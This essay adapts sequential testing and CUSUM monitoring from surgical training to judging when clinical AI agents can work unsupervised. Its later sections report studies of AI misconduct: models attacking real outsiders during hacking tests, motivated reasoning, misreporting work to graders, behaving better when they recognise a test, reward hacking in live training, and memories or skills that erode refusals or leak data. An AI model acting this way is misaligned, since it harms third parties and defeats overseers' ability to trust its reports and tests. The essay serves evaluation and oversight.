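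The committee chooses four numbers in advance. Let *p*₁ be a failure rate it would accept and *p*₀ a rate it would not. Let *α* be the risk it will tolerate of passing someone whose true rate is *p*₀, and *β* the risk of rejecting someone whose true rate is *p*₁. After each case, it calculates how many times as likely that result would be if the failure rate were *p*₁ as it would be if the rate were *p*₀.

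*Learning curve for full-endoscopic lumbar decompression via interlaminar approach*, a study of spinal surgery, set *p*₁ at 20% and *p*₀ at 40%. With these rates, an acceptable surgeon succeeds 80% of the time and an unacceptable one 60%, so each success is 80/60, or 1.33, times as likely to come from the acceptable surgeon. Each failure is half as likely. Multiplying these ratios together gives the weight of the whole record. It is easier to add their natural logarithms (ln), so each case changes a running total by

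- ln[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)] = +0.29 for a success
- ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) = −0.69 for a failure

Testing stops with a pass when the total reaches ln[(1 − *β*)/*α*], and with a rejection when it falls to ln[*β*/(1 − *α*)]. If *α* and *β* are both 5%, these thresholds are +2.94 and −2.94, and at either one the record is 19 times as likely under one rate as under the other.

Wald's test assumes that the performer isn't changing. A surgeon learning a new operation is, so many studies of trainees use a modified version called the learning-curve cumulative sum, or LC-CUSUM. It uses the same weights, but the score can never fall below zero:

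*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)

Here *S*ₜ is the score after case *t*, *W*ₜ is the weight for that case, and the score starts at zero. The trainee passes when the score reaches a decision limit, *h*. Until then she counts as inadequate, so a lack of evidence can't help her pass.

The table follows one imaginary trainee on both charts, using the surgical study's rates. The error risks for Wald's test are 5%, and *h* is also set at 2.94.

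| Case | Result | Wald's total | LC-CUSUM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | Failure | −0.41 | 0 |
| 3 | Failure | −1.10 | 0 |
| 4 | Success | −0.81 | 0.29 |
| 5 | Failure | −1.50 | 0 |
| 6–11 | Six successes | 0.22 | 1.73 |
| 12 | Failure | −0.47 | 1.03 |
| 13–18 | Six successes | 1.25 | 2.76 |
| 19 | Success | 1.54 | 3.05 (pass) |
| 20–24 | Five successes | 2.98 (pass) | – |

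Wald's test takes five more cases because its total still includes the three early failures, which the LC-CUSUM had erased by case 5. Ignoring those failures is fair to a learner, because her first attempts are weak evidence of her present skill. But a poor trainee's score also restarts whenever it hits zero, and with enough cases she will have a lucky run and pass. The 5% limit on wrongly passing someone therefore applies only to Wald's test. For an LC-CUSUM, the committee has to choose *h* for a stated number of cases, usually with simulations.

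Wald's test is the better choice for an agent that hasn't changed. The agent's early failures came from the same system that a clinic is now assessing, so erasing them discards good evidence. The clinic would have reason to restart the score after an update, but not after a run of failures.

The LC-CUSUM shows how much learning varies between tasks. In *Applying a statistical method in transvaginal ultrasound training*, the chart signalled proficiency at recognising one form of endometriosis after 20 scans and another after 44. *Student Attainment of Proficiency in a Clinical Skill* found that veterinary students also differed from one another on the same task, so a single required number of cases would have been wrong for most of them.

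The chart's usefulness depends on how success is defined. The spinal surgery study counted an operation as a success if it took no more than 80 minutes, the surgeon's average for an older technique. *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals* counted egg collections in which the doctor retrieved at least half the eggs, which is closer to the patient's goal. For an agent, counting every unedited reply as a success would bring back the problem of lenient reviewers.

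An agent also has to fail much less often than a novice surgeon, which makes the test longer. If the clinic would accept a failure rate of 1% but not 3%, still with error risks of 5%, each success adds only 0.02 to the score, and the agent needs 145 successes in a row to pass. A single failure cancels about 54 successes. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would need about 290 cases on average to reach a decision, compared with roughly 500 for a fixed-size test with the same error risks. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.3%, even an agent that never failed would need 1,470 cases.

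### Watching for later decline

Once a trainee has passed, the ordinary CUSUM chart monitors her for decline. It assumes she is adequate, so each failure now adds 0.69 to the score and each success subtracts 0.29, and the score again cannot fall below zero. With the limit at 2.94, five failures in a row or six in eight cases would raise an alarm. *Learning curve for microscopic unilateral laminectomy for bilateral decompression surgery* switched a surgeon to this chart as soon as the LC-CUSUM had signalled proficiency, and the study of egg collections also used continuous monitoring for senior doctors.

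The floor has a different purpose here, which is to keep old successes from hiding a recent decline. Without it, a surgeon with 500 good operations could build up so much credit that she would have to fail dozens of times before anyone noticed.

For the agent with rates of 1% and 3%, any three failures within 20 consecutive cases would raise the alarm. More scattered failures take longer to show up. If an update raised the true rate from 1% to 3%, the alarm would usually take well over 100 reviewed cases. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but raise more false alarms, and any chart that runs long enough will produce some. The clinic has to decide how many false alarms it can investigate.

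### When the system changes during the count

All the limits above assume that one unchanging system produced every case. *Defining competency in flexible cystoscopy* shows how an average can mislead when performance changes. It followed a trainee through 383 procedures as they learned to examine the bladder with a camera. The failure rate was 38% in the first third, 13% in the second and 6% in the last. The average is 19%, about three times the rate in the last third. If an update had made an agent worse, the average would instead make it look safer than it is.

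The simplest remedy is to restart the count after every change. This requires no assumptions about how similar the versions are, but an agent that changes every 100 cases will never complete 250. Restarting also penalises a company for fixing a fault. The delay depends on case volume. A busy messaging agent might complete 250 cases in a week, whereas Doctronic's system was still in its first phase after seven months.

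A clinic can instead discount the old cases. If each old case has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the effective number of cases is the new cases plus *w* times the old ones. Suppose the old version had 250 clean cases and the new one has 50. The limit is 5.8% if the clinic counts only the new cases and 1.0% if it counts all 300 in full. If *w* is 0.5, the effective number is 175 and the limit is 1.7%. Fifty cases are too few to determine what *w* should be, so somebody has to judge how much the update changed the system. The company that made the update will usually have the best information and the strongest reason to choose a high *w*.

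An agent that accumulates memory has no single update at which to discount earlier cases. Instead, each case could count slightly less than the one after it, for example 99% as much. The weights would then never add up to more than 100 cases, however long the agent works, so even a perfect record could not bring the limit below about 3%.

The third method is to run both versions on the same stored cases. Suppose the old version gets 30 of 1,000 wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong. If they had been tested on different sets of 1,000 cases, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time by chance. When both are tested on the same cases, the clinic can ignore those that both got right or both got wrong. Suppose that leaves 15 that only the old version got wrong and 5 that only the new one did. If the versions were equally good, these 20 cases would split at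 least this unevenly only about 4% of the time. The doctors can also read the five new errors, which may be more useful than the percentage.

Paired testing would suit Doctronic's idea of tuning its system to escalate fewer cases. If the new version approved four more of every 100 requests, running both versions on 1,000 stored requests would identify about 40 new approvals for doctors to review. Even if the doctors found all 40 sound, up to 7% of such approvals could still be wrong. The method works here only if the new version asks patients the same questions, because the stored requests don't contain answers to new ones.

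A paired test compares the new version with the old one, so its value depends on how thoroughly the old one was tested. Suppose the old version had no failures in 1,250 cases, and the new one introduces none in 1,000 replayed cases. The upper limits are 0.24% for the old version's failure rate and 0.30% for the rate of newly introduced failures, so the new version's failure rate could be as high as 0.54%, and it could rise again with each later update.

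For a large update, it is safest to run paired tests to catch obvious damage and then restart the count. For small, frequent updates, it is more realistic to run paired tests on a large set of stored cases and then review some new ones. Discounting is the weakest of the three methods on its own because its result depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure in time.

### Rare, severe harms

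Counting supervised cases works badly for rare but severe harms. Suppose doctors in Doctronic's third phase read 200 of 2,000 renewals, and one renewal in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. The chance that the 200 include at least one such error is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. If reviewers catch only half the errors they see, the chance of finding one falls to about 10%. Meanwhile, patients will have received two dangerous renewals on average.

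To show that an error occurs less than once in 10,000 cases, a clinic would need about 30,000 cases with no errors. A surgeon who made mistakes that rarely might never make one in her career, but an agent with the same error rate that sends a million replies a year would make about 100 mistakes a year.

A clinic can reduce the number of supervised cases it needs by testing the dangerous situation directly. Suppose one message in 500 mentions an urgent symptom. The clinic sends its agent 1,000 staged messages with urgent symptoms buried in them, and the agent catches every one. Its miss rate is then below 0.3%, so it should miss an urgent symptom in fewer than about six of every million ordinary messages. Reaching the same limit by reviewing ordinary messages would take about 500,000 of them. This holds only if the staged symptoms are as hard to spot as real ones and the agent treats staged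 and real messages alike.

Engineers can verify some safeguards without a statistical test. Utah requires future proposals for AI systems that start new prescriptions to include deterministic, rules-based guardrails, according to the office's FAQ. If a rule blocks tretinoin whenever a patient reports that she is pregnant, engineers can confirm that it works by reading the code and trying every answer the form accepts, without waiting for pregnant patients to arrive. The rule won't help a patient who doesn't yet know she is pregnant.

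Staged messages and fixed rules cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, so the list of risks in an EPA description is especially useful. Reviewers can find other dangers by asking what a minor error might have done to a different patient. If the system overlooks an old kidney result and the patient comes to no harm, the committee may record a low-risk disagreement, but the same oversight could seriously harm a patient whose kidneys are failing.

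## Judging honesty, humility and conduct when unobserved

A committee sees how a trainee performs under supervision, but the permission it grants covers unsupervised work, so it also has to judge whether the trainee will be as careful and candid when nobody is checking. Ten Cate and Chen (2020) report in *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* that clinicians generally weigh more factors when they entrust a trainee with patients than when they only assess her. A supervisor can fill in an assessment form by judging skill alone, but before she leaves the room she also needs to know whether the trainee will call her back.

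### Five features of a trustworthy trainee

Ten Cate and Chen compared 13 publications on what supervisors look for and found five recurring features: agency, reliability, integrity, capability and humility. A 2008 study by Tara Kennedy had already identified four, which ICE Blog's *Helping Students Grapple with Mixed Messages* lists as knowledge and skill, discernment of limitations, conscientiousness and truthfulness. Agency, which is roughly initiative, was added later.

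The second column of the table condenses the definitions in Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues (2024), *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education*. The other two columns apply those definitions to an AI agent.

| Feature | In a trainee | In an AI agent | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Acts when something needs doing, even outside her strict duties | Reports problems nobody asked about, but stays within its permissions | Count actions it takes beyond the task |
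| Reliability | Is consistent, predictable and conscientious | Handles similar cases alike and finishes the job | Replay the same case |
| Integrity | Tells the truth and decides in the patient's interest | Gives an accurate account of its work, including failures | Compare its account with the log |
| Capability | Can do the task in varied settings and in reasonable time | Does the task accurately for all the patients it covers | Measure errors in reviewed work |
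| Humility | Knows her limits, asks for help and learns from mistakes | Admits ignorance and hands over cases beyond its scope | Stage questions it can't answer and cases it shouldn't handle |

Agency is the hardest quality to carry over from residents to AI agents. A good resident speaks up when she notices that another doctor's patient is getting the wrong dose, but an AI agent that acts outside its duties may be doing what its limits exist to prevent. A clinic would want its message-answering agent to alert a nurse when a patient who asks about her cholesterol also mentions chest pain, but not to change her prescription on its own.

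The five features overlap with an older, more general model from 1995, in which Roger Mayer and two colleagues divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues argue that benevolence separates trust from a bet. An actuary can estimate someone's ability and integrity, and an investor can buy shares in a company she doesn't trust. A supervisor who trusts a resident also believes that the resident means to do right by the patient. The five-feature scheme doesn't list benevolence separately but includes it within reliability, integrity and humility.

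### Why humility matters most without a supervisor

In Mayer's definition, trusting someone means accepting that you may be unable to monitor or control what they do. Entrustment is an unusual kind of trust because a clinical supervisor usually can step in. But once she has left the room, she can often do so only if the trainee asks. Gin and colleagues therefore treat humility as the feature that most distinguishes a trustworthy trainee from a trustworthy person in general.

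Some simple arithmetic shows how much it can matter. Suppose a share *k* of cases is beyond a resident's ability, and she asks for help with a share *h* of those. Working unsupervised, she will tackle alone a share of cases she can't handle equal to

*k*(1 − *h*)

One resident finds 10 cases in every 100 too hard and asks for help with 9 of them. A more skilled colleague finds only 5 too hard but asks for help with just 1. While a supervisor checks everything, the first resident looks worse because she needs help twice as often. Once both work alone, she is safer because she handles only 1 case that is too hard for her without asking for help, compared with her colleague's 4.

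Asking for help can count against a trainee. Gin and colleagues describe a tension between wanting to perform well and wanting honest feedback, and say that trainees need to trust their supervisors to respond to an admission of weakness with support instead of a rebuke. If a programme punishes trainees for asking questions, they will soon ask fewer. AI training could create a similar pressure if it rewards finished tasks more than honest reports of failure.

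### How well supervisors judge conduct

Supervisors can base trust on credentials alone (presumptive trust), on a first impression, or on evidence accumulated from working with the trainee (grounded trust). Patients rarely have grounded trust. They have to presume that the hospital has good reasons for letting a trainee treat them, which isn't always true. At workshops and conferences in 2022 and 2023, ten Cate asked 329 clinical educators whether they had ever signed off a trainee without full confidence that she had met critical objectives. Many remembered doing so, although an informal poll of people who attend such events can't show how common it is.

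The American studies described earlier give some evidence that ratings of professionalism and communication predict patients' later complaints and reviews. But patients' opinions are a poor test of honesty, because a doctor can be kind and clear with a patient and still conceal a mistake that the patient would never notice.

The views of nurses and other residents help with this, because few people could keep up a performance in front of their colleagues for several years. A supervisor can also check a resident's account now and then, for example by asking a patient whether anyone examined her abdomen.

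### Measuring candour and restraint in AI agents

In their 2025 proposal for AI tools, Gin and colleagues kept Mayer's three headings. Testers have since found ways to measure parts of them, sometimes under other names.

A test of knowledge can count right answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance. The rate of guessing is then the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and admissions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of April 2026 tests by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly, compared with about 41% for the best earlier model. The rate of guessing can't be calculated from that score alone. It would be 25% if the model answered 10% of the questions wrongly and admitted ignorance on the other 30%, and 100% if it never admitted ignorance.

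Other tests in the same set came closer to measuring humility. Some checked whether a model would invent the output of a tool it didn't have, as earlier models often had. Mythos Preview passed 84.8% of these, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model, but it still failed about one in seven. If the message-answering agent can't reach the laboratory's system, it should say so, because inventing a potassium result would be far more dangerous. Mythos Preview also passed 80% of tests with questions based on a false premise.

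Judging escalation requires measuring both how many of the cases that need a doctor the system escalates and how many it escalates unnecessarily. A system that escalated every case would miss none but would be useless. Utah's published results allow a rough calculation. Of every 100 requests, Doctronic's system escalated about 19 appropriately and 9 overcautiously, and recommended renewing about 7 that the first doctor thought needed more information. If all 7 should have gone to a doctor, the system escalated 19 of the 26 requests that needed one, or 73%. Counting only the 2 or so renewals that neither doctor would support, it escalated 19 of 21, or about 90%. If Doctronic tunes the system to reduce overcautious escalations, it should also show that these percentages haven't fallen.

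Testers can measure an agent's honesty about its own work by comparing its account with what it actually did. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flawed code unreported. But superficial checks can fail. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as peralice describes testing Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with a tempting shortcut. According to peralice, the model's explanations were so plausible that the automatic graders seemed to be raising false alarms. A closer look at the code showed that the graders were right and that the model had misreported the numbers its solutions used.

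Impossible tasks are a good test of humility, since the right response is to report that the task can't be done. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally set one when it misconfigured a test of hacking ability. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. AISI reports that the attempt did no damage. It counts such cheating with an automated monitor, which it checked against examples that people had found by hand, and it treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

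Developers combine many of these measures in an alignment assessment, which they publish when they release a model. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, for example, covers resistance to misuse, risky unprompted actions, invented facts, flattery, and replies that are too discouraging or preachy. Like a diploma, such an assessment gives a clinic a reason for presumptive trust, but the developer is assessing its own product and hasn't tested the model with the clinic's instructions, tools and patients.

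### Stated judgement and actual conduct

In July 2026, AISI tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, as was then normal for these tests, and ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its actions went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a stranger.

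In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI then recreated that run in a simulation. They paused the model just before the attack and edited its summary of its own work, adding evidence that the stranger was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

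The experiment supports the earlier doubt about assessing an agent by interview. Five of the six other models the team tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the team asked only whether the stranger was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and behaviour in just three models.

Mythos 5's reasoning was also biased. It often concluded that the stranger was simulated, on evidence that didn't support this, such as a file suggesting that the person used an AI coding assistant. Every clearly invalid argument the team found favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. A resident who doesn't want to wake the consultant does something similar when she persuades herself that a scan can wait until morning. A test of truthfulness wouldn't detect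 this, because she isn't lying to anyone else.

Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5 supports a harsher reading. It found that the model sometimes acts recklessly or destructively while pursuing a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates it is aware that these actions are transgressive. That analysis wasn't specifically about the July incident, so the two explanations could be right about different cases.

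All of AISI's experiments involved cybersecurity tasks, in which breaking into systems is part of the job, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to other work. A clinic's agent has less reason to attack anyone, but it could have the same gap between judgement and conduct. For example, it might correctly answer that it must never advise patients to stop a medicine, then advise a patient to stop one at the end of a long, friendly exchange. Because of that summer's incidents, Anthropic changed its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, which its *System Card* (2026) for its September models puts at "low rather than very low".

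### When an agent recognises a test

Newer Claude models did much better in a larger AISI experiment with 100 simulated hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models were also much more likely to recognise that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would remain outside a test.

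AI models now very commonly recognise when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's main figure for the same model is 43%, but it covers only cases where investigators examining the model's internal activity during audits found that recognising a test was linked to a concrete choice. The comparable figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of whether this recognition makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

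peralice measured the effect directly in one tempting task, by adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour:

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An examiner who always used the line would conclude that the new version had almost stopped cheating. Without the line, cheating fell by only about two-fifths, so the improvement is real but much smaller than it looks in an announced test. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and a single task can't show how the model behaves in general.

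This also weakens the case for staged messages. Handling 1,000 of them without a failure puts the agent's failure rate below 0.3% only if it treats them like real ones. If it recognises 96% of them as tests, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises to 7.2%. That figure also assumes the clinic can identify those 40, and agents don't always mention their suspicions.

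Test results can also be too pessimistic. An agent that believes its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than it otherwise would, because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such misconduct as important evidence, partly because some models also say in real use that their surroundings are simulated.

A clinic can get better evidence from ordinary work. If it picks messages for review at random after the agent has replied, the agent can't tell from the messages which ones a doctor will read. The clinic can also search old logs. After three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found a fourth among records that its first search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it then scanned roughly 481 million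 transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that scan, and found no other incidents as severe. No hospital could search a resident's career that way. However, a Claude model reviewing other Claude models' transcripts may share those models' blind spots.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies, with the same access as employees, instead of only testing the finished model, partly because models can recognize tests. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the proposal. But the idea is familiar from teaching hospitals, where supervisors learn more about a trainee from months on the same ward than from an examination.

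### Can a machine have integrity?

Some accounts of trustworthiness seem to exclude present AI systems. Banu's *Whom Do We Trust?* requires competence, predictability and responsiveness, and predictability includes having the relevant reasons for doing what one is trusted to do. Clark (2024) argues that anyone trustworthy in a business relationship must understand her social situation, reason properly about the obligations it creates, and make sure she acts on them. If an AI agent only produces text that resembles such reasoning, it doesn't qualify, however well it behaves. In Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues' terms, the hospital would be betting on the agent, not trusting it.

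Clark also argues that organisations can have the necessary capacities, so being human isn't a requirement. This doesn't show that an AI agent has them, but it suggests judging the agent by what it can do rather than what it is made of.

Gin and colleagues (2025) define an AI tool's benevolence as alignment with ethical principles. This avoids much of the difficulty, because assessors can look for such alignment in the tool's behaviour without deciding whether it cares about anyone. But Mayer defined benevolence in terms of intentions, so the new definition changes the word's meaning. A patient who hears that her clinic's AI is "benevolent" will probably assume that it wishes her well.

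In *AI-PACE*, a framework for teaching doctors about AI, McGrath, Kim and colleagues (2026) think that even "trust" understates the skill clinicians need. They want doctors to assess an AI system's output as they would a junior colleague's work, knowing where the system tends to fail. That is sensible advice while someone reads the output, but it doesn't help a committee decide when people can stop reading it.

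For that decision, the committee needs to know why an agent behaves well, because the reason affects what it will do in a new situation. In AISI's 100 tasks, neither Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, whereas GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles. Both have the same score, but GPT-5.5 seems more likely to go ahead if someone removes the obstacles. A committee can act on that difference without deciding whether either model has integrity in the philosophical sense.

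The evidence about reasons is weaker than the evidence about conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues took the reasons from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove the behaviour, and they call this part of their results indicative. A committee could test a stated reason by changing the circumstances. If an agent says it didn't advise a patient about her tablets because that was outside its task, the clinic can stage the same request with the nurse off duty, an insistent patient and an answer that looks easy, and see whether the agent still refuses.

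## How AI systems change after deployment

A committee's evidence about an agent's conduct describes one version of that agent. How soon the evidence goes out of date depends on how the agent learns. At least one commercial product can now have several new versions in a day.

### Products that learn from use

The clearest documented case is Composer, a model that writes and edits code inside the programming tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor's engineers retrain the model on users' reactions, a practice that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. They use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a scoring rule rates what a model does and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Coding models usually practise on simulated tasks. Cursor's engineers could simulate a programmer's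 computer fairly well but found the programmer much harder to simulate, so they trained Composer on the reactions of real programmers.

In each round, Cursor's software records how people respond to the current version of the model, across billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and converts the responses into scores. The engineers use the scores to adjust all the model's weights, test the new version for serious regressions, and release it if it passes. A round takes about five hours, so at full pace a customer could use more than 30 versions in a week, all called Composer.

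Speed matters because scores are most useful when they come from the version the engineers are training. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps anyone.

Other agents learn by writing things down, while their weights stay the same. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, runs a built-in background review that turns finished tasks into saved skills. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source agent OpenClaw can also load skills from files, and researchers have built add-on methods that let such agents write their own.

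The weights of most medical AI systems still don't change between releases, though the vendor may update guidelines and settings in the meantime, as Doctronic promised to do. In Zhu and colleagues' survey of more than 300 studies, self-improving clinical agents are still an aspiration. Most of the evidence about what continuous learning does to an agent therefore comes from coding and office work, where mistakes do less harm.

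### Gains and losses in skill

A round of live training improves Composer modestly. Cursor gave some users an updated Composer 1.5 and compared them with users of the existing version. The agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give a sample size. Small gains can still add up when updates come every few hours.

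Saved skills can make a much larger difference. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put four agents through 25 series of 21 related tasks. After each task, the researchers wiped the conversation, files and everything else except the agent's skill library. The last three tasks in each series were harmless and ran in a new session, so any difference from an agent without a library had to come from the skills.

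Claude Code completed 27% of these final jobs without saved skills and 65% with skills written by a method called AutoSkill. Experience could also make an agent worse, as when Codex fell from 60% to 33% using another method, SkillClaw. These results show that the way an agent records its experience can matter as much as the experience itself. Each percentage comes from 75 jobs scored by a second AI judge, which Mao and colleagues used to check the first. All the agents ran on the same model from the Chinese company MiniMax, so the results don't show how Claude Code or Codex would do with their makers' own models.

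Training the weights carries a different danger, catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it had learned earlier as it learns something new. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in an agent that operates a computer and trains itself on tasks chosen from its own recent failures. After this training, the agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided, although nobody had trained it to do either.

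When a provider replaces a model, its skill and conduct can both change at once. Cursor says that Composer 2.5 handles long tasks and complicated instructions better than Composer 2, and that its communication style and the effort it spends on a job have also changed. Both versions started from the same open model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor also says that existing benchmarks don't capture the changes in behaviour well. Such changes can be large, as the steep fall in attacks between Mythos 5 and its successor showed. That change was an improvement, but a hospital whose supplier switched versions overnight could not be sure that the next one would be too.

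### Bad habits from a flawed score

Cursor's engineers also report that Composer learned two forms of reward hacking from live training. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing what the scoring rule was meant to encourage.

Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command. The engineers originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. The engineers fixed this by scoring invalid calls as failures.

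The other habit was harder to recognise as a fault. Part of the score came from the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose marks for code it didn't write, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The engineers wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but their scoring rule didn't penalise asking too often. They noticed the change on a monitoring chart and rewrote the rule before Composer stopped making edits.

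An assessor who counted how often the system asked for help would have recorded growing humility. To find out whether that was right, she would have had to check whether the users' requests it asked about were really unclear. A clinic could create the same problem by scoring its message-answering agent on how rarely nurses correct it, since the agent could score well by handing over every awkward message.

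Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users complain when a model cheats, whereas a simulation just gives it a higher score. This is plausible for code, where Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. It is much less plausible for medicine, where a patient wrongly told that her breathlessness is nothing to worry about may give the agent top marks and feel grateful for months.

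Cursor's experience is probably not unique. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, which language models often learned to exploit without being told to. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that developers' own reports on recent leading models also describe reward hacking.

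### When experience erodes caution

An agent can become less careful without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work on real software bugs for three rounds and summarise the strategies that had worked. They then gave it a separate set of requests for harmful code, with its notes from the bug fixing available. It refused 54.4% of these requests, down from 99.4% before the exercise, and the share in which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

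The researchers attribute this to agents relying on past experience without checking whether it applies. When they told the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, the refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%, still far below where it started.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how an agent's memory can turn what worked under particular conditions into a general habit. The agent stores interactions that earned good feedback and retrieves the ones that resemble the current case. Shao and colleagues tested this with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, using agent memories they had written. With those memories, leading models of 2025 such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often chose whatever had earned high marks before, even against the interests of the user or the business. Without the memories, none of the models did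 so in any case. In the medical example, an agent whose memories showed good feedback for reassuring people told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply.

The decline can be sudden. In a simulated customer service job lasting 100 rounds, the agent's conduct stayed steady until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, this happened because the agent had granted one unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The timing is approximate because the researchers checked its conduct only every ten rounds, with ten test questions each time. When they instead tracked models that retrained their own weights for 200 steps, safety declined gradually.

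A skill that an AI system saves during one job can cause harm in a later one. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as its standard way of setting up a project. Much later, another user asks for the standard setup, and the agent follows the saved skill and leaks that person's settings. Without the skill, it would have handled the same request safely.

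Their 21-task series mixed malicious and harmless tasks to see how often this happens. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote some unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the final session, where every task was harmless. A committee that looked only at completed work would have promoted Claude Code with AutoSkill, which had improved from 27% to 65%. But that pairing did something harmful in 19% of the final tasks, compared with none when it had no skills.

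Malicious requests caused most of this harm. When the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the final session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In the two pairings they studied more closely, just three malicious tasks raised the rate from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%.

The two studies measured different failures, so they may disagree less than they seem to about whether ordinary work is dangerous. Shao's team tested whether an experienced agent would still refuse a bad request, while Mao's team mainly tested whether it would cause harm when nobody wanted it to. A clinic has to worry about both. Few patients will try to corrupt its message-answering agent, but some will push for antibiotics or a sick note, and a pleased patient gives the agent the same signal as the customer who was happy with his refund.

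Even a change in workflow can make an AI system less safe. Shao and colleagues used software to search for the most accurate workflow for a set of coding problems. The resulting workflow produced three answers and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the combining step favored the most detailed answer, which is often the most harmful one when the request is harmful.

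### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models trained on examples of insecure code then misbehaved in areas unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The finding shows that a narrow change can have broad effects. Because the examples were deliberately bad, it doesn't show how often ordinary updates have such effects.

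Reward hacking may spread in a similar way. Hu and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model that learns to cheat at its training tasks may also become more willing to deceive people, sabotage research or carry out cyberattacks. If so, a habit like Composer's broken tool calls could be a sign of wider misconduct as well as a nuisance, though Cursor reports no such misconduct.

Good conduct can generalise too. OpenAI found that training a model on realistic situations calling for traits such as truthfulness improved its results on several unrelated tests of conduct. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the work with public materials and got the same result on one small OpenAI model. The effect was much weaker on the other models tested, perhaps because the training data weren't good enough for newer models or those models had less room to improve.

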